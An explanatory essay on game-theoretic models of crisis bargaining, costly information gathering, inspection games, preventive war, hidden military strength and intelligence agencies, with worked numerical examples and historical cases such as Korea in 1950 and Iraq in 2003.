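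In one of the paper's examples, the receiver wins half the time on average, war costs each side 3/16, and δ is 1/2. The receiver's chance of winning then lies between 25% and 75%, and its war payoff lies between 0.0625 and 0.5625, averaging 0.3125. A receiver that has not learned its strength accepts any offer of at least 0.3125, while one that has learned it accepts any offer of at least its actual war payoff.

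If the proposer were sure that the receiver had not learned its own strength, it would offer 0.3125, the receiver's expected payoff from war. The receiver would accept, and the proposer would keep the remaining 0.6875.

An informed receiver is harder to deal with because the proposer does not know what it will accept. Suppose the proposer raises its offer by a small amount ε. It then avoids war with receivers whose war payoff was just above the old offer, a fraction ε/0.5 of all receivers. These receivers are barely willing to settle, so the proposer keeps everything each war would have destroyed, which is 0.375, for a total gain of 0.75ε. But the proposer also gives ε more to every receiver that would have accepted the old offer. It therefore stops raising its offer at 0.4375, where 75% of receivers accept and the other 25% fight.

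### The offer that gives the most reason to learn

Learning helps the receiver only if it changes the receiver's decision. Without learning, the receiver accepts an offer of 0.4375. There is a 25% chance that its war payoff is higher than the offer, in which case fighting would bring it 0.0625 more on average. Learning is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.0625, or about 0.016.

At an offer of 0.3125, the receiver has a 50% chance of doing better by fighting, and the average gain in those cases is 0.125, so learning is worth 0.0625, four times as much. Learning becomes less valuable again if the offer falls further. An uninformed receiver would refuse an offer of 0.2, so learning would help only if the receiver turned out weak enough to accept, and it is worth 0.019.

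The value of learning thus peaks at the offer that takes all the surplus from an uninformed receiver. That offer leaves the receiver indifferent between accepting and fighting, and information is worth most to an indifferent agent, as it was for the agent facing a strong or weak rival. The result does not depend on the example's numbers or on strength being uniformly distributed.

### Why the receiver has to be unpredictable

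If k is below 0.016, the receiver learns its own strength no matter which of the two offers it expects. The proposer therefore offers 0.4375, and war occurs 25% of the time. If k is above 0.0625, the receiver never learns its strength, the proposer offers 0.3125, and there is no war.

Between these values, the proposer cannot correctly predict whether the receiver has learned and also base its offer on that prediction. When k = 0.04, for example, a proposer that expects an uninformed receiver offers 0.3125. Learning is then worth 0.0625, which is more than k, so the receiver would have learned. If the proposer instead expects an informed receiver, it offers 0.4375. Learning is then worth only 0.016, which is less than k, so the receiver would not have learned.

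In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. The only equilibrium here requires the receiver to use a mixed strategy, choosing between actions at random with set probabilities so that the proposer cannot predict the choice. The proposer then has higher-order uncertainty, meaning it is unsure what its rival knows as well as how strong its rival is.

The probabilities follow from two conditions. A receiver randomises only if the value of learning equals its cost. In this example, the value of learning is (0.5625 − x)² at any offer x above the average war payoff. Setting this equal to the cost of 0.04 gives an offer of 0.3625.

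The receiver must also learn its own strength often enough for the proposer to want to make this offer. Let σ be the probability that it learns. If the receiver is informed, the proposer still gains 0.75ε by raising the offer by ε, but now loses 0.6ε, since 60% of informed receivers accept 0.3625. If the receiver is uninformed, the proposer loses the full ε, because the receiver would have accepted anyway. The expected gains and losses balance when 0.15σ = 1 − σ, so σ is about 87%. Since 40% of informed receivers refuse the offer, war occurs in about 35% of crises.

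| Learning cost k | Chance the receiver learns | Offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.016 | 100% | 0.4375 | 25% |
| 0.025 | 94% | 0.404 | 30% |
| 0.04 | 87% | 0.3625 | 35% |
| Just below 0.0625 | 80% | just above 0.3125 | nearly 40% |
| Above 0.0625 | 0 | 0.3125 | 0 |

As learning becomes more expensive, the receiver learns less often, yet war becomes more likely. The receiver will pay a higher price only if it expects a worse offer, and the worse offer increases the risk of war more than less frequent learning reduces it. Once the price passes 0.0625, the receiver stops learning and the risk of war drops from nearly 40% to zero.

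The receiver need not literally toss a coin. If its learning cost varies slightly around 0.04 for reasons the proposer cannot see, it can learn whenever the cost is on the low side, and the proposer will be just as unsure whether it has learned. *Strategic information gathering before a contract is offered* (Cremer, Khalil and Rochet, 1998) had earlier shown the same pattern in a model of contracts, where an agent that can gather information before receiving an offer also randomises when the cost is intermediate.

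In the moderate range, the receiver gains from being able to learn only because it gets a better offer, since the benefit of the learning itself equals its cost. At k = 0.04 it gets 0.3625, compared with 0.3125 if it could not learn. The proposer's payoff falls from 0.69 to 0.47, far more than the receiver gains, because the two sides now lose resources to war and to the learning. A proposer would therefore give up a good deal to keep its rival from learning its own strength.

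### Accidental wars

The offer to an informed receiver was more generous than the offer to an uninformed one because the costs of war were large relative to the uncertainty. When strength affects only the chance of winning, the offer to an informed receiver exceeds the weakest receiver's war payoff by the two sides' combined war costs, while the offer to an uninformed receiver exceeds it by δ/2. So the proposer offers an informed receiver less when δ is more than twice the combined costs.

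Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 1/16 and δ is 7/8, with even odds on average as before. The receiver's chance of winning now ranges from 6% to 94%, and its war payoff from 0 to 0.875. The proposer would offer 0.4375 to an uninformed receiver but only 0.125 to an informed one. Only one in seven informed receivers accepts 0.125, and the rest fight. The proposer accepts this much war because fighting does little damage, and an offer high enough to satisfy more of the strong receivers would give all the weak ones more than they need to accept.

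An uninformed receiver expects 0.4375 from war, so it refuses 0.125 and any other offer below 0.4375. A compromise between the two offers would therefore concede more than the stingy one and still be refused by an uninformed receiver. At moderate learning costs, between 0.009 and 0.109 in this example, the proposer therefore randomises between the two offers and the receiver randomises over whether to learn. By making the stingy offer instead of the generous one, the proposer gains 0.056 if the receiver is informed and loses 0.125 if it is uninformed. The proposer is indifferent between the offers when the receiver is informed 69% of the time.

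At k = 0.05, the proposer makes the stingy offer 59% of the time. In 18% of crises, this offer goes to a receiver that has not learned its strength, and the two sides fight. Gibilisco and colleagues call such wars accidental. If the proposer had known that the receiver was uninformed, it would have offered 0.4375, and the receiver would have accepted. The receiver would also have accepted the stingy offer in one case in seven if it had learned its strength.

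In this example, the risk of war is 86% when the cost of learning, k, is low enough that the receiver always learns its strength. The risk jumps to 90% as k passes 0.009, because some receivers that would have discovered they were weak now fight instead. It then falls as the proposer makes the generous offer more often, reaching 35% just below k = 0.109 and zero above that. Moderate learning costs again carry the highest risk, but the peak is now at the lower end of the moderate range. A country trying to reduce the risk by slightly raising or lowering the cost of learning would need to know which of the two situations it was in.

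### Uncertainty about the receiver's own costs

Strength can also lower the receiver's war costs without changing its chance of winning. A government might discover that its voters would tolerate a long war. The proposer's prospects in war then do not depend on the receiver's strength, so the proposer has less reason to make a different offer to an informed receiver. In the first example, the informed offer falls from 0.4375 to 0.375, much closer to the uninformed offer of 0.3125. Learning is therefore worth more to a receiver that expects the informed offer, which now always learns when k is below 0.035, rather than 0.016.

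Surprisingly, more uncertainty about the receiver's own costs sometimes makes war less likely, which never happens when the uncertainty concerns only the chance of winning. In an example that Gibilisco and colleagues plot, the receiver starts learning every time once δ passes 0.9. It then always finds out when it is weak enough to accept a stingy offer, so the risk of war falls from 71% to 67%.

This result depends on an unusual kind of war, in which no division of the prize would suit both sides. If only costs are uncertain and δ is more than twice the combined war costs, the strongest receivers must expect to benefit from fighting even apart from the prize, and this benefit must exceed the proposer's cost. In the example with a 67% risk, half of the wars are of this kind. A leader who expects war to make him popular might fit the description, but such wars differ greatly from those in Fearon's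 puzzle, where fighting always destroys something the two sides could have shared.

### If the offer comes first

Before it sees the offer, the receiver has to decide whether to learn its own strength, and the results depend heavily on this order. Suppose instead that, in the low-uncertainty example with k = 0.04, the receiver sees the offer first. If the offer is 0.3625 or slightly more, learning isn't worth its cost, so the receiver accepts without checking. The proposer makes this offer because it keeps about 0.64, compared with the 0.45 it could expect from bargaining with an informed receiver, and there is no war. When the receiver had to decide in advance, the same offer led to war 35% of the time.

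Gibilisco and colleagues describe this as buying the receiver's ignorance. In the example, the proposer would do so unless k were below about 0.00024, so nearly all the danger disappears. They defend their own order by noting that in a fluid crisis nobody can say exactly when a state learns relative to the bargaining. They think the reverse order may suit a scheduled summit better.

With high uncertainty, however, making the offer first can lead to war. In the example with war costs of 1/16, the proposer would have to offer 0.61 to stop the receiver from learning at k = 0.04. It could instead offer 0.26, just enough to make the receiver learn and sometimes accept. Both offers would leave it worse off than fighting an uninformed receiver, which gives it 0.4375. So it makes an offer that the receiver is sure to refuse, and the two fight although neither has learned anything. This happens whenever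 k is between about 0.036 and 0.056. At higher values of k, the proposer offers enough to stop the receiver from learning, and there is no war.

Dang (2006), in *Alternating Offer Bargaining with Endogenous Information*, found a similar failure in trade. Suppose an asset is worth either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The buyer always values it at 0.05 more than this and the seller at 0.05 less, so both know that a sale would benefit them. If the buyer offers 1.55, giving up its entire expected gain, the seller can accept and gain 0.10 on average, or pay to learn the value and sell only if it is low, gaining 0.30 on average before the cost of the information. The seller would therefore check if information cost less than 0.20, and any sale would leave the buyer paying 1.55 for an asset worth 1.05 to it. To avoid this, the buyer offers too little for an uninformed seller to accept. In this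 example, when information costs between about 0.05 and 0.20, neither side buys it and there is no trade.

At lower costs, the buyer in Dang's model learns the value itself, and trade takes place a little more than half the time. At costs above 0.20, trade is certain. Moderate costs are therefore again the worst, even though both sides can learn and the responder sees the offer first. However, Dang assumed that each side can see whether the other has learned, while the proposer in *Learning When to Fight* cannot see this. *Bargaining and Information Acquisition* (Chatterjee, Dong and Hoshino, 2025) studies learning after an offer as the cost of learning approaches zero.

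### If the proposer can see who has learned

Suppose the proposer can see whether the receiver has learned its own strength before the offer. In the low-uncertainty example, learning then raises the offer from 0.3125 to 0.4375, so the receiver learns whenever k is below about 0.14. At k = 0.04, the risk of war falls from 35% under secret learning to 25%, because the proposer makes the offer that suits an informed receiver. At k = 0.1, the risk rises from zero to 25%, because the receiver now learns in order to get the better offer, which it could not have obtained by learning in secret.

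In the high-uncertainty example, a receiver would get a worse offer if the other side could see that it had learned its own strength. It would therefore learn only at costs below 0.009, and above that there would be no war. But to get the better offer, it would have to prove that it had not tested its strength. Gibilisco and colleagues consider such proof implausible and find it easier to imagine a state publicising its military exercises while keeping the results secret.

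Some experimental evidence suggests that visibility matters. In *Intransparency of Information Acquisition*, Gehrig, Güth and Levinsky let proposers buy information about what their partner would get if bargaining failed. Responders accepted more offers when they could see whether the proposer had bought the information. This support is only indirect, because the proposers were learning about someone else rather than themselves. They also bought too much information in every version of the experiment, which is a reason to doubt that people choose the right amount.

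Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Gathering Information Before Signing a Contract*, report more encouraging results from a laboratory experiment with 508 participants. Theory helped predict the relative sizes of the offers, when people gathered information, and when bargaining would end inefficiently. But the experiment was about contracts, and nobody has tested whether states randomise in the way the crisis model requires.

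### Partial answers and further offers

Real states can usually learn a little about their strength by holding a small exercise or testing one missile, whereas the receiver in the model learns its strength exactly or not at all. This restriction creates the higher-order uncertainty. Gibilisco and colleagues point out that in related economic models, where the responder can choose how much to learn, the proposer is never unsure whether the responder is informed. A receiver can settle for a rough estimate instead of randomising when learning its exact strength would take too many resources. Rational inattention assumes this kind of choice, so the accidental wars may partly result from treating learning as all or nothing.

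*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that a side that observes a limited number of noisy signals about relative strength can face a higher risk of war than if it had seen none, although enough signals eventually reduce the risk. Imprecision also affects whether a proposer will try to keep the other side from learning. *Gathering Imperfect Information before Signing a Contract* (Terstiege 2016) finds that the principal deters the agent from acquiring imperfect information only when that information is expensive, whereas earlier work had found that the principal always deters the agent from acquiring perfect information.

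Agreement can be delayed even when a proposer whose first offer fails can try again, so the single offer may not be the more serious weakness it might seem. Standard theory predicts that a seller making frequent offers to a buyer whose valuation it does not know will reach agreement almost immediately, as long as both know that a sale would benefit them. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, showed that agreement can be delayed when the buyer is unsure whether the seller knows its valuation.

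Their argument assumes that there is no delay and derives a contradiction. A seller that knows the buyer's valuation is high can get nearly that full valuation. An uninformed seller could imitate it and get nearly everything from a high-value buyer, while still selling cheaply to a low-value one. But a high-value buyer could hold out briefly until an uninformed seller cut its price, and keep the difference. The seller and the buyer cannot both get the same money, so agreement must take time. The argument requires some standard restrictions on what each side infers from unexpected offers, and a possibility that the seller is completely certain of the buyer's valuation. If the best-informed seller could only be 99% sure, the delay would disappear.

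A delayed sale involves no fighting, but two sides can also bargain while they fight. Fearon and Jin (2021) found, in the draft paper *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, that private information about military capability can lead to long wars even when the sides can make frequent offers. Both papers suggest that further offers would not remove the problem. Neither shows that moderate learning costs would still be the most dangerous with further offers, because in both the private information exists from the start.

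### A different spread of strengths

The assumption that all strengths are equally likely matters less. Let C be the combined war costs, G the share of informed receivers that accept an offer, and g the density of receivers whose war payoff is exactly equal to it. In the low-uncertainty case, with strength affecting only the chance of winning, the proposer is content with its offer when

σCg = σG + (1 − σ).

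The left side is the gain from avoiding war with slightly stronger receivers, and the right side is the cost of paying more to those that would have accepted anyway. Solving for σ and multiplying by the share of informed receivers that refuse, 1 − G, gives

risk of war = 1 / (1 + C × g/(1 − G)).

A higher learning cost means a lower offer, so the risk rises with the learning cost as long as g/(1 − G) is smaller at lower offers. This condition holds for the uniform distribution and for a bell curve, but it can fail if most receivers are of similar strength and a few are much stronger.

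The assumption that only one side learns is harder to relax. If the proposer could also learn about its own strength, its offer might reveal what it had found, and the receiver would have to interpret the offer before answering. Gibilisco and colleagues leave that case open. In *On bargaining with endogenous information*, Dang let both sides of a trade learn secretly and found that, when the cost of information was intermediate, no trade occurred in any pure-strategy equilibrium. This suggests higher-order uncertainty would remain if both sides could learn, but it does not show how often they would fight.

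### Whose beliefs are mistaken?

When strength affects only the chance of winning, every war in the model involves a mistaken belief held by the proposer. If the proposer had known the receiver's war payoff, it would have offered that amount and kept the rest. Its beliefs are still calibrated, because it knows how often receivers learn their own strength and how that strength varies. In the high-uncertainty case, the proposer can also be mistaken about what the receiver knows, and this mistake alone can cause a war.

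In the low-uncertainty example, by contrast, the receiver's errors prevent wars. Every receiver that fights knows exactly what it can expect from fighting, and only uninformed receivers make mistakes. At k = 0.04, 40% of the uninformed receivers accept the offer because they do not know that they would do better to fight. If they knew, they would be better off and there would be more wars, unless the proposer changed its offer.

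For the same reason, it is hard to test the model by checking whether wars follow periods of uncertainty. States decide how much to learn partly based on the offers they expect, so a correlation between uncertainty and war could have several causes. Gibilisco and colleagues cite work by Denis Tchaouchev on fifteenth-century artillery, which found that uncertainty about cannon fuelled conflict until battles showed what cannon could do. They suggest this could test their prediction for uncertainty about relative power. But older theories, in which states cannot choose to learn, also predict that such uncertainty leads to war, so the finding gives little reason to prefer this model.

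The model also does not show how well rivals would come to know each other, since neither side can investigate the other. The receiver can only test its own strength, and unlike a state that arms in secret, it cannot use the time to become stronger. Yet the proposer would have good reason to investigate. In the low-uncertainty example, when the receiver's cost of learning is low, the proposer expects 0.45. If it could discover the receiver's strength before making its offer, it would expect 0.69. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.23 of the prize for reliable information about that strength.

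## Spying on a rival that chooses what to hide

In the low-uncertainty example, chance has already fixed the receiver's strength, so spying by the proposer can reveal that strength but not change it. But much of what a government wants to know about a rival depends on the rival's own decisions, such as whether to build a missile or move an army to the border. A rival that expects to be spied on may make those decisions differently.

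If spying were certain to catch secret arming, the rival would not arm. The observer would then be using resources to confirm what it already knew, so it would stop looking, and the rival could safely arm. No pair of predictable plans is stable, so in equilibrium both sides use mixed strategies.

### An inspection game

The simplest model of this situation is an inspection game. An observer decides whether to look and a rival decides whether to arm in secret, each without knowing the other's choice. Looking costs the observer k. If the rival has armed, looking reveals it in time to save the observer a loss of L. The rival gains g if it arms unseen, loses F if the observer catches it, and gets nothing if it does not arm.

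If the rival arms with probability a, a look saves the observer a × L on average. The observer is indifferent between looking and not looking when

a = k/L.

If the observer looks with probability v, arming brings the rival (1 − v) × g − v × F on average. This is zero, so that the rival is indifferent too, when

v = g/(g + F).

If k is less than L, these two probabilities form the only equilibrium. The observer would always look if the rival armed more often than k/L, and would never look if the rival armed less often.

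With k/L = 0.05, g = 1 and F = 4, the rival arms 5% of the time and the observer looks 20% of the time. The observer misses 80% of the cases in which the rival arms, so undetected arming happens 4% of the time. If the cost of looking falls to a tenth of its original level, undetected arming falls to 0.4%, even though the observer still looks 20% of the time. The drop comes entirely from the rival arming a tenth as often, because the observer is now willing to look on much weaker suspicion.

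| Case | Rival arms | Observer looks | Undetected arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| k/L = 0.05, g = 1, F = 4 | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Looking costs a tenth as much | 0.5% | 20% | 0.4% |
| The rival loses 9 instead of 4 if caught | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| A look detects arming only half the time | 10% | 40% | 8% |

A heavier penalty does not reduce arming. The observer responds by looking less, so slightly more arming goes undetected. This happens because each side's probability has to keep the other side indifferent, so it depends on the other side's payoffs.

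The observer's beliefs are calibrated throughout, but it is wrong in the 4% of cases where the rival has armed and the observer doesn't look. When the cost of looking falls, errors fall in proportion, as they do for an agent that samples over time, but here the observer gathers no more evidence than before.

The rival can also spend resources on hiding, but this helps only if it works well enough to defeat constant observation. Suppose a look detects arming with probability d. The rival then arms with probability k/(dL), and the observer looks often enough to keep the overall chance of detection at 20%. Camouflage that lowers d from 90% to 30% gains the rival nothing, because the observer responds by looking 67% of the time instead of 22%. Once d falls below 20%, arming pays even if the observer always looks, so the probability of arming jumps from 25% to 100%.

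The observer would do better if it could commit to looking. If it visibly bound itself to look slightly more than 20% of the time, the rival would never arm, and the observer would lose about 0.01L on average from looking. In the equilibrium without commitment, it loses 0.05L, counting both the looks and the arming it misses. But a mere promise to keep looking isn't credible, because once the rival has stopped arming, the observer gains nothing by looking.

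### Uncertainty that the rivals create

Neither side of the inspection game has private information at the start. The rival creates it by arming unpredictably. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, showed that this can happen in a wide range of crises. In their models, two states with no private information invest in military capacity and then bargain, and the payoffs of a war depend on these investments. The states have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. This result explains how the private information that Fearon's explanation assumed can arise.

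Jackson and Morelli (2007) summarise the reasoning in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*. If certain levels of arms were sure to keep the peace, either state could save the expense of arming and still enjoy the peace, because its rival could not see what it had. Those levels therefore could not last. Two states known to be unarmed would also be in an unstable position if each could gain by secretly arming and demanding more.

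States can go to war even when they see each other's arms perfectly. In Jackson and Morelli's model, countries choose how much to arm, observe each other's choices exactly and then decide whether to fight. If the costs of war are neither very high nor very low, war still happens with some probability. Two countries that matched each other's arms and never fought would each be tempted to spend a little less, since a small difference in arms would not make a costly war worth starting. The countries therefore vary their arms unpredictably, and sometimes a heavily armed one meets a lightly armed one and attacks. No country in this model has a mistaken belief when it attacks. These wars happen because the countries cannot make a binding settlement, which Jackson and Morelli note would prevent them.

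The order of decisions also matters. In an earlier model by Robert Powell, countries take turns adjusting their arms, so each must choose a level that will still protect it after the other has responded. The result is a stalemate without war. Jackson and Morelli attribute the difference to whether any part of one country's military effort is still undecided when the other responds.

### Striking without proof

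Arms usually take time to build, so an observer can attack before they are ready. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied cases where the observer cannot be sure whether arming has begun. They found that peace prevails if the decision to arm is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters arming. If arming can go undetected, a rival may try to finish before the observer can respond, and an observer that knows this may strike without conclusive evidence.

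The observer in their model gets its intelligence for free. If the rival has armed, the observer receives a warning with probability d. There are no false alarms, and the observer goes to war whenever it is warned. Without a warning, it has to decide whether to believe that the rival hasn't armed.

Suppose that arming costs the rival 0.1 of the prize, that new weapons would let it take an extra 0.4 from the observer, and that a preventive war would cost the observer 0.2. If the observer has had no warning, it is indifferent between striking and waiting when it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival has armed, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The rival is indifferent about arming when it has a 25% chance of getting away with it. Debs and Monteiro's formulas then give these results.

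| Chance of a warning if the rival arms | Rival arms | Observer strikes without a warning | Risk of war | Share of wars against a rival that had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| Just below 75% | 80% | almost never | 60% | almost none |
| 75% or more | 0 | never | 0 | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove that, throughout the range where war is possible, better detection lowers both the risk of war and the share of wars fought by mistake. Their formulas also imply that the rival arms more often as detection improves, until detection is good enough that it stops arming altogether. With better detection, the absence of a warning is stronger evidence that the rival isn't arming, so the observer is less inclined to strike without one. The rival exploits this by arming more often, until an observer that gets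 no warning again sees a 50% chance that the rival is arming.

Most of the benefit in this example comes when the chance of detection reaches 75%. An intelligence service that raised it from zero to 70% would reduce the risk of war from 75% to 62%, and another five points would eliminate the risk. As in the inspection game with camouflage, the result depends on whether detection is likely enough that the rival would expect to lose by arming.

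The observer might instead offer the rival concessions not to arm. Debs and Monteiro found that, in a version of the game with no fixed end, this can fail however much the two sides care about the future. The rival must receive concessions in every period to make restraint worthwhile, and these make a preventive war more attractive to the observer. The bargain holds only if the observer loses less in each period from the concessions than from a preventive war, with the war's losses averaged over the time it would keep the rival from arming.

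Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, both in their article and in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a 2013 debate with the political scientist David Lake. They argue that Iraq could not credibly promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and the United States could not verify that it wasn't developing them. Iraq turned out not to have nuclear weapons. In his reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, Lake called the article an important addition to the theory and said its key innovation was the delay between arming and the effects of arming. The model shows how such a war could result from a calibrated suspicion, though American leaders may have just been too sure of what they would find.

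### False alarms and jamming

Real intelligence also produces false alarms. In most inspection games, the inspector discovers the truth before punishing anyone, but a government considering bombing a suspected weapons site may have to act on a report that could be wrong. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models this decision. A weaker state chooses whether to build a bomb, and a stronger state receives a report on that choice. Only the stronger state knows the report's precision, which is the probability that it is correct. The weaker state can avoid an attack by not building and opening its facilities to inspection, but this may expose military secrets or make it look weak, and it refuses if the harm would be too great.

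Suppose the weaker state gets 1 from a bomb that survives, 0.6 from peace without a bomb, 0.3 from an attack when it has no bomb, and 0 from an attack when it has one. The stronger state gets 1 from peace with no bomb, 0.6 from attacking a bomb builder, 0.4 from attacking a state that has built none, and 0 if a bomb survives. The precision of its intelligence is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%.

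In this example, a state that refuses inspection builds a bomb 24% of the time. The stronger state attacks only if its intelligence reports a bomb and is more than 76% precise. With less precise intelligence, the risk of attacking an innocent state is too great. The stronger state attacks in 14% of cases, and about 30% of those attacks are mistaken.

The weaker state may also have a jamming device, which it uses only when it builds a bomb and which makes the report worthless half the time. Biran and colleagues prove that the device makes the weaker state worse off. In the example, the weaker state now builds a bomb 35% of the time. Because a bomb is more likely, the stronger state attacks after a report of one whenever its precision is above 68%, and attacks rise to 22% of cases. The weaker state's expected payoff falls from 0.58 to 0.57. It would do better if it could credibly give up jamming,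 but nobody would believe a bomb builder's promise not to jam.

The results are more troubling if the weaker state expects its opponent's intelligence to be poor (in this example, less than 54% precise on average). The weaker state then builds a bomb more than half the time. The stronger state attacks after every report of a bomb and, if its own intelligence is poor enough, even after a report of no bomb. It can therefore mistakenly attack a state that has built nothing, even though the report was correct, because it is right to give its own intelligence little weight.

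The weaker state's beliefs about the spying matter as much as the spying itself. If the intelligence is poor but the weaker state thinks it is good, the weaker state builds less often, and the stronger state has less reason to attack. Biran and colleagues show that the weaker state can be better off with this false belief than with the truth. Underestimating the intelligence, however, hurts the weaker state.

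Biran and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier one by Baliga and Sjöström, in which a weaker state can refuse inspection and use the ambiguity to deter an attack by a stronger state without paying for a bomb. More ambiguity makes building less likely in that model, because the stronger state may leave a country alone if it thinks the country already has a bomb. In Biran and colleagues' model, the stronger state wants to destroy any bomb that exists, and less reliable intelligence never makes building less likely. Whether a state gains from ambiguity therefore depends on whether its opponent would hold back or attack if it suspected a bomb.

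### Hiding strength in Korea

A weak side may bluff, but a strong side sometimes hides its strength, as China did in Korea in 1950.

At the end of September 1950, the United States had to decide whether to send its forces into North Korea. It concluded that the risk of Chinese intervention was negligible, partly because it saw none of the preparations a serious intervention would require. In late November its Far East Command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. In fact, China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea by mountain roads. They hid themselves, their animals and their equipment by day. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. General MacArthur began an offensive on 24 November, and the Chinese army decisively defeated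 it.

In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev asks why China hid an army that might have deterred the Americans if they had seen it. He argues that a strong side wants its opponent to believe it is strong while they bargain, but weak if they are going to fight. If the Americans had known about the Chinese troops, they could have bombed them before the battle or committed more forces.

In Slantchev's model, a side that is either strong or weak makes a demand. Its opponent can accept the demand or refuse it and fight, and can pay to mobilise more forces before fighting. Mobilising is worth the expense only against a strong enemy. Suppose that a strong side wins 80% of the time against an opponent that hasn't mobilised and 55% against one that has, while a weak side wins 40% and 35% of the time in the same two cases. Mobilising costs the opponent 0.1, and war costs each side another 0.1. The opponent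 then mobilises if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other side is strong.

A strong side that demands 0.75 reveals its strength, because a weak side would not take the risk. Suppose the opponent accepts this demand 53% of the time, and otherwise mobilises and fights. Suppose it accepts a demand of 0.6, which a weak side would also make, 90% of the time, and otherwise fights without mobilising. The strong side's expected payoff is then 0.61 from either demand. If it pretends to be weak, it gets less from a settlement but fights on much better terms if the negotiation fails. If 40% of the sides making demands are strong and half of those pretend to be weak, an opponent that hears the modest demand should put the chance that the other side is strong at exactly 25%, and has no reason to mobilise. In 2% of crises, the opponent goes to war unprepared against a strong enemy.

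The opponent in this model cannot gather information and can only draw conclusions from the demand. It misjudges how hard to fight as well as whether to settle. The Americans in Korea did search, but their aircraft did not find the army. In the inspection game, this corresponds to a low d, which the rival worked hard to keep low. Slantchev concludes that the absence of a costly signal is not clear evidence of weakness. An observer that sees no preparations should still consider how likely it would have been to see them if they existed.

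Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. If so, a strong state that hides its strength usually does so by choice, and it must value surprise more than a better chance of a good settlement. States would make this choice most often where an early attack could destroy exposed forces, as American air power threatened to do in Korea.

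### An agency with its own preferences

So far, the observer has been a single agent that receives its own reports. But leaders depend on intelligence agencies, diplomats and generals, who may want different things. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021, preliminary draft) shows that this alone can lead to war.

In Davis's model, a leader does not know how strong their own state is, but an agency and a rival leader both do. The agency reports to the leader without having to prove anything, and the leader then makes the rival an offer. The agency values victory more than the leader does.

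Suppose the state would win a war 75% of the time if its strength is high, 50% if it is medium and never if it is low. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The rival accepts 0.15 against a high-strength state and 0.4 against a medium-strength one, which leaves the leader with 0.85 or 0.6. Suppose also that the agency values victory at 1.5, while the leader values it at 1. At medium strength, the agency gets 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65 from war and 0.6 from a settlement, so it prefers war.

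The agency has no reason to lie when its state is weak, because it does not want a war it is sure to lose. But it reports high strength when the strength is only medium, because the leader then makes an offer the rival will refuse. The leader understands the agency's motives and can infer from a report of high strength only that the strength is not low. If high and medium strength are equally likely, offering 0.15 brings the leader 0.625 on average, and offering 0.4 brings 0.6. The leader therefore offers 0.15, and there is war half the time.

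With an honest agency, the leader would average 0.725 and never fight. The leader should therefore give up as much as 0.1 of the prize for an honest report. Using it for more collection would not help, because the agency already has the answer and the obstacle is that its preferences differ from the leader's. Davis draws on Crawford and Sobel's standard result that the more two parties' preferences differ, the less information can pass between them when messages are free and unverifiable.

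To isolate the cause of war, Davis assumes that a rival knows a state's strength better than the state's own leader does, and concedes that this is implausible. The argument also applies to reports about other states, where the leader's ignorance is easier to believe. An agency that favours war could exaggerate how far a rival's weapons programme has advanced, or understate how well the rival's army would fight. Davis cites Jost's research on China, which argues that some ways of organising a security bureaucracy restrict the flow of information and leave leaders with incorrect beliefs. Jost's explanation relies more on psychological bias than Davis's does, but evidence that leaders were misinformed would fit both.

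An outsider could easily mistake such a leader for an inattentive or deluded one, even though the leader and the agency are both calibrated. The state as a whole has paid for and holds information that would have prevented the war its leader starts.

### Satellites and surprise attacks

The models of hidden arming predict that if observation becomes good enough, secret preparations should no longer be worthwhile and rivals should attempt them less. Reconnaissance satellites are the best candidate for a historical test, because they made one kind of preparation, the massing of large forces, much harder to hide.

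Before satellites, photographing another country's territory usually meant flying over it, at considerable risk. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. For decades only a handful of nations had satellites. Wilson (2021), in *More to See and More to Hide*, describes how satellites and launches have since become much cheaper, and *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (2021) counts at least 25 nations with remote sensing technology.

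Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, examined militarised conflicts between countries from 1950 to 2010. They found that governments operating reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to suffer a large-scale attack by another state, controlling for alliances, power and proximity. In a summary for the political science site Good Authority, they add that a limited test on commercial satellite imagery also pointed to a lower risk of attack. This result rests on much less evidence, because high-quality commercial images were widely available for only about the last decade of their data.

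Their explanation, in an article for the Lowy Institute, is that satellites, unlike human spies and computer intrusions, keep working after the target learns of them. A government can arrest a spy or close a gap in its computer defences, but shooting down a satellite could start a war. A state that finds such a gap in its enemy's defences therefore has reason to keep quiet and use it in an attack, because mentioning it in a negotiation would let the enemy close it. A state watched by satellite knows it is under observation and cannot count on surprise if it attacks, so the side with the satellite has less reason to strike first out of fear.

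A satellite comes close to providing the commitment that the observer in the inspection game could not make. The observer's promise to keep looking wasn't credible because each look cost something and achieved nothing once the rival had stopped arming. Most of a satellite's expense comes before the first picture, and it keeps passing overhead whether or not anyone suspects an attack. If Early and Gartzke are right, part of the deterrent effect comes from the openness of the observation, so a secret method that gathered the same facts might deter less.

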